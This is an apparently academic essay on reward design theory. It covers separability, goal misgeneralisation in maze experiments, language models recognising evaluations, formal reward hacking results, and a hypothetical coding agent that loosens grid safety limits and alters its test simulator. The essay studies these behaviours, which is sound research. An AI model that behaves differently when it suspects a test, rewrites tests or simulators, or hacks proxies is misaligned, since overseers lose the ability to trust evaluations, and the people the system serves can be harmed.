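Suppose the target class is the agents that are certain to begin with one particular sequence of 50 *a*'s and *b*'s when every percept is blank. An environment that sends blank percepts and gives a reward of 1 for the complete sequence separates this class, because only its members have V = 1. A learner that starts by tossing a fair coin for each action completes the sequence about once in 2⁵⁰ attempts. At a million attempts per second, its first success takes about 36 years on average. REINFORCE scales each update by the reward, so it leaves the policy unchanged until the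 learner receives its first reward.

The designer can instead give a reward of 1 with probability 1/50 after each correct action, as long as all the earlier actions were also correct. Members again have V = 1 and all other agents have less, so this environment separates the same class. But the learner now gets rewards from the start. The theorem does not distinguish between the two environments, although only the first is hopeless for training.

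A learner can also get rewards and still move away from the target. Suppose an agent without memory plays *a* with the same probability *p* in each of two rounds, and the environment gives 1 for *aa*, 1/2 for *bb* and 0 otherwise. Then

$$V=p^2+\tfrac12(1-p)^2,$$

and the slope of V is 3*p* − 1. If *p* starts at 0.2, the slope is negative. A learner that takes small steps uphill therefore ends at "always *b*" with V = 1/2, although "always *a*" has V = 1.

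A lottery that chooses "always *a*" with probability *w* and "always *b*" otherwise has V = 1/2 + *w*/2, which increases steadily as *w* goes from 0 to 1. The agent has no memory, so it cannot carry out this lottery. V is linear along mixtures, but a learner usually changes its action probabilities directly, and V can fall along that path before it rises.

### Situations outside training

Histories that never occur in training contribute nothing to V there, so two agents that act alike throughout training have the same V, even if one behaves terribly elsewhere. The training environment therefore does not separate the agents that behave well everywhere from the rest, though a different environment may.

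In practice, a positive probability of a situation occurring in training is not enough. Suppose the situation occurs in one episode in a million and bad behaviour in it reduces the reward by 1. The bad behaviour then lowers V by one millionth, and the situation has about a 90% chance of never occurring in 100,000 training episodes.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent remains competent outside its training environment but pursues a goal the designer did not intend. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies this in small mazes. Each training maze contained a goal object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step. It saw an image of the maze and could move in four directions.

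If red crosses are the only objects in the training mazes, an agent that seeks them behaves there just like one that seeks anything red, any cross, or any object. All of these agents can have the same V in training.

Brown and Young trained 12 agents on a single goal each, with one agent for each combination of three colours and four shapes. They then trained copies of these agents on a second goal, which gave 96 more. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. To test what the agents had learned to pursue, they put each one in mazes with two objects and recorded which object it reached first. Each agent ran 100 episodes with each of 276 pairs of objects, which included colours and shapes that no agent had seen in training.

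The choices were fairly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young scored the objects so that the difference between two scores predicted the agent's choice. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The rewards did not require this consistency, since the training mazes never offered a choice between two goals.

Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. The first goal still affected choices after training on the second, even if the two goals shared no features. When the goals shared a feature, such as colour, the agents valued that feature more and were slower to value the new feature in the second goal. In those cases, reversing the order of the two stages could change the final preferences considerably. An agent's preferences outside training therefore depended on its whole training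 history, not just on the last environment in which it earned high rewards.

Brown and Young also developed a method for predicting these preferences. It describes an agent by a few numbers, such as how much the agent values each feature, and simulates how training would change them. The separability theorem leaves open which of the many agents with equal V training will produce, and a method like this addresses that question. They tested it with 298 agents, including some trained with distracting objects, but only in what they call a deliberately controlled toy setting.

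### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may also behave differently because it can tell that it is being tested. If its percepts reveal this with certainty, no test history can occur in real use, so the agent's total reward in the test does not limit what it does afterwards.

Training still puts some pressure on the behaviour of an agent that recognises tests imperfectly, though not necessarily in the direction the designer wants. Suppose an agent behaves badly whenever it believes it is in real use, mistakes 10% of tests for real use, and loses a reward of 1 each time it misbehaves in a test. Its V is 0.1 below that of an agent that always behaves well. Further training can recover the full 0.1 either by removing the bad behaviour or by teaching the agent to recognise every test.

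In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models can tell evaluations from real use. They collected 746 records of interactions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to classify them. For each model, they chose the questions, up to five, that worked best on a fifth of the records, because questions that suit one model can work poorly on another.

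The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation gets a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen record of real use, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect recognition. The models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). In each closed-source family, the newest model scored highest.

These numbers partly reflect how the researchers built the test. Every judge rated records from Claude models as more typical of real use than records from GPT or Gemini models. Which model produced a record explained about 11% of the variation in scores, and Li and colleagues developed a partial correction for this. They also measured only what models can recognise when asked, and a model that can recognise a test may not think about it unprompted or act on it.

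Models also sometimes say, unprompted, that they may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. They also cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned such suspicions in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. The rise could mean that training made the model better at recognising tests, or only that it made the model more likely to mention its suspicions.

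*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of a frontier model because the model so often said it was being evaluated. It also describes work by Hua and colleagues, who changed a model's internal activations and made it behave more as it does in real use. Like an extended environment, this method gives the tester access to the agent itself.

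### When a higher score means worse behaviour

The rewards discussed so far correctly measure what the designer wants in the situations that occur, but often a reward is only a proxy for it. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when optimising a proxy can make behaviour worse according to the true reward. They call the two rewards hackable if the proxy ranks some policy above another while the true reward ranks them the other way round.

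In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, the two rewards are hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, and the true reward ranks it below.

If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal occurs among deterministic policies. The proxy leaves out only the kitchen, which can at most cancel an advantage of one room. But reversals can occur with random policies. A robot that cleans the attic with probability 1/2, and never cleans another room, has a proxy total and a true total of 1/2. The proxy ranks it above a robot that always cleans only the kitchen, which has a proxy total of 0 but a true total of 1.

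This is an instance of a general theorem. If we consider all memoryless policies, including random ones, two Markov rewards are hackable unless one gives every policy the same V or both rank all policies identically.

For policies that can use the whole history, Skalse and colleagues use a lottery to prove that if two rewards are not hackable and neither is constant, they rank all policies identically. Under these assumptions, some policy is best under both rewards and some policy is worst under both. A lottery can choose the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. Any policy π has the same true total as the lottery with λ = α for some α, and the same proxy total as the lottery with λ = β for some β. If α is less than β, a lottery with λ between them has a higher true total than π but a lower proxy total, which contradicts the assumption that the rewards are not hackable.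 A similar contradiction follows if α is greater than β. α and β must therefore be equal for every policy, so both rewards give the same ranking.

A memoryless policy usually cannot act as such a lottery, but its V is still a linear function of its occupancy vector. Let *u* and *v* be the directions, as vectors of length 1, in which the true and proxy totals rise fastest among these vectors. If *u* and *v* differ, a small step in the direction *u* − *v* raises the true total and lowers the proxy total, because

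$$u\cdot(u-v)=1-u\cdot v>0,\qquad v\cdot(u-v)=u\cdot v-1<0.$$

A policy that gives every action a positive probability can be changed slightly in any direction. Unless the proxy and true rewards increase in the same direction, one of these changes will raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward, so the pair is hackable. For the same reason, considering only policies close to optimal under the proxy, or only nearly deterministic policies, doesn't rule out hacking.

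Skalse and colleagues claimed that, for a finite set of policies, every reward has a non-constant proxy that ranks the policies differently without reversing any pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that this claim is false if the policies' occupancy vectors all lie on one line. With two policies, for instance, a non-constant proxy must rank them either as the true reward does or in reverse.

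The same paper considers a designer whose reward is right but whose simulator has the wrong transition probabilities. On any set of policies that leaves room for small steps in every direction, the simulator reverses the order of some pair of policies unless it ranks all of them correctly or gives them all the same V. Using a finite set of policies does not, in general, guarantee that such reversals can be avoided. But for a designer who can ignore small reversals, the paper gives a safe horizon within which no larger ones occur.

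A reversed pair can exist without training ever moving from the better policy to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues make no assumption about the path that training takes, because they think one cannot rely on finding an optimal policy. They acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. It covers complex behaviour with a low proxy total and a high true total, for example, even if training is very unlikely to find it. They give the example of a robot solving climate change while learning to wash dishes.

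*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the condition of Skalse and colleagues, which concerns the whole ranking of policies, too restrictive. Its alternative definition, as restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Hacking then occurs when the optimal policy under the proxy has a lower true total than the reference policy. Suppose the reference robot cleans one room and the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom. A robot with the best proxy total cleans at least two rooms, so this would not count as hacking, even though the proxy ranks some random policies in the wrong order.

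### How much a designer would have to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) also studies optimal policies. The agent knows its environment perfectly and maximizes a fixed proxy that depends only on outcomes. The designer must choose the proxy without knowing how the environment works.

The definition of a catastrophic outcome uses two baselines. The first is the value of a policy chosen without any information, such as a robot with an untrained network, which falls over and lies there. The second is the value of perfectly optimising a reward unrelated to the designer's wishes. The second value is assumed to be close to zero and far below the first, because a very capable agent would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. An outcome is catastrophic if its value falls below a safety threshold *c* between the two baselines.

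Suppose the agent's expected true reward is at least *c*. Under their assumptions, the number of bits of information that the proxy contains about the true reward must be at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\,D(c\,\|\,m).$$

Here *p* is the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. *m* is the average true reward from optimising an unrelated reward, plus half its standard deviation. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities *c* and *m*. Roughly, *D* reflects how hard it is to identify a safe outcome, and 1/*p* how many alternatives the designer must specify in case some are unattainable.

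Marklund and colleagues argue that this amount of information is prohibitive in practice. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. But *D* depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one. If *c* = 1/2 and *m* is one in a billion, *D* is about 14 bits. If *p* is one in a million, the bound is then about 14 million bits, or less than two megabytes. For *D* to reach a terabyte, *m* would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion, and the theorem doesn't show that safe outcomes are that rare.

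It also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one gives no information about another. A second version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups.

The final theorem is more encouraging. It adds a penalty for moving away from the best uninformed policies, similar to the divergence penalty discussed earlier. If some of these policies are better than others in the real environment, even a tiny amount of information about the true reward can be enough for a proxy that improves on them, provided the penalty is strong enough. Limiting how hard the agent optimises can therefore help when a better proxy is unavailable.

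Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy counts power cuts and checks whether the code passes tests in a simulator. The agent loosens the safety limits that trigger shutdowns, which reduces the count, and then changes the simulator so that the code still passes.

Marklund and colleagues compare this to a case that Zhong and colleagues reported in 2026, in which agents improved their benchmark results by modifying unit tests, the short programs that check whether code works. If the environment gives a reward of 1 whenever all tests pass, an agent that repairs the code and an agent that rewrites the tests both have V = 1. The designer can remove this tie by running a protected copy of the tests. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually fix a failure once they know about it, but they think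 there are too many possible failures to exclude in advance.

### Do trained agents aim at reward?

An agent that rewrites tests may be seeking a high score, or it may just have a habit that earned reward in training. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that people too readily assume the agent is seeking the score. In his account, reward is a number that the training program uses to strengthen whatever led to it. The resulting network can earn high rewards without representing reward or wanting it.

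Some critics accept a narrower claim, that running a trained policy does not necessarily produce a system that acts to maximize its reward function. They think this is clearly true of current methods but are less sure about much more capable systems. Another reply is that researchers keep the training methods whose policies score well and drop the rest, which might favour policies that pursue reward. Defenders of Turner's view answer that this selection is probably too weak to have that effect.

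They also disagree about how readily agents will learn to cheat. Both sides accept that training environments are software and contain flaws, and that an agent that finds a cheat will earn reward for it and become more likely to repeat it. But Turner's defenders expect training to build on strategies that already work, so they think an agent will find a cheat only if it is close to one of those strategies.

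If trained agents aim at reward, results about optimal agents help to predict what they will do in new situations, since they will look for whatever earns reward there. It is then a serious warning if a proxy reverses the ranking of two policies, because a capable agent would search for the one the proxy wrongly favours. If Turner is right, V describes which behaviour training strengthened, but it doesn't show what the agent will pursue after histories that training never included, even if the agent is optimal in training.

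The maze experiments fit Turner's view, because the agents still valued features of the first goal after a second stage of training that gave no reward for those features. But the networks received only images as input and could not observe their rewards, so the experiments are weak evidence about language models, which can reason about how someone will score them. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Schoen and Nitishinskaya that OpenAI's o3 model began to reason this way purely because of reinforcement learning for capabilities. A model could reason this way because it wants reward or because it has some other goal, and either could produce the same V in training.

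### Reward design as mechanism design

Mechanism design is the part of economics that studies which rules lead self-interested people to produce a desired result. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes reward design as mechanism design with one agent. The reward function corresponds to the payment rule, the desired behaviour to the desired result, and the optimal policy to the agent's best response.

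Reward hacking corresponds to a failure of incentive compatibility, the property that an agent does best by behaving honestly. A second-price auction has this property because the winner pays the second-highest bid rather than their own. Someone who values an item at 10 and faces a rival bid of 7 gains 3 by bidding 10. Bidding 12 gains no more, and bidding 5 loses the item.

The comparison with mechanism design fits the question of which agents a reward can make optimal. A mechanism designer cares about the best response and doesn't need to rank the others, so separability has no counterpart in mechanism design. The comparison also assumes that the agent finds its best response. Garrido-Merchán warns that a method that works for planning in a known environment may not work for learning in an unknown one.

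He also claims that everything known about the limits of mechanism design applies to reward design, which is too strong for a single agent. The impossibility theorems he cites, by Arrow and by Gibbard and Satterthwaite, concern rules that combine the preferences of several people. With one person, a rule that picks that person's favourite option gives them no reason to lie. The theorems do apply to one of his examples, in which a developer combines the judgements of several human raters into one reward. No environment separates the deterministic agents because V averages over mixtures, which is not a consequence of these theorems.

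A closer parallel is the principal–agent problem, in which an employer pays for results because the worker's effort is hidden. If two levels of effort always lead to the same results, no contract based on results can pay them differently. Likewise, no reward based on the history can distinguish between equivalent agents.
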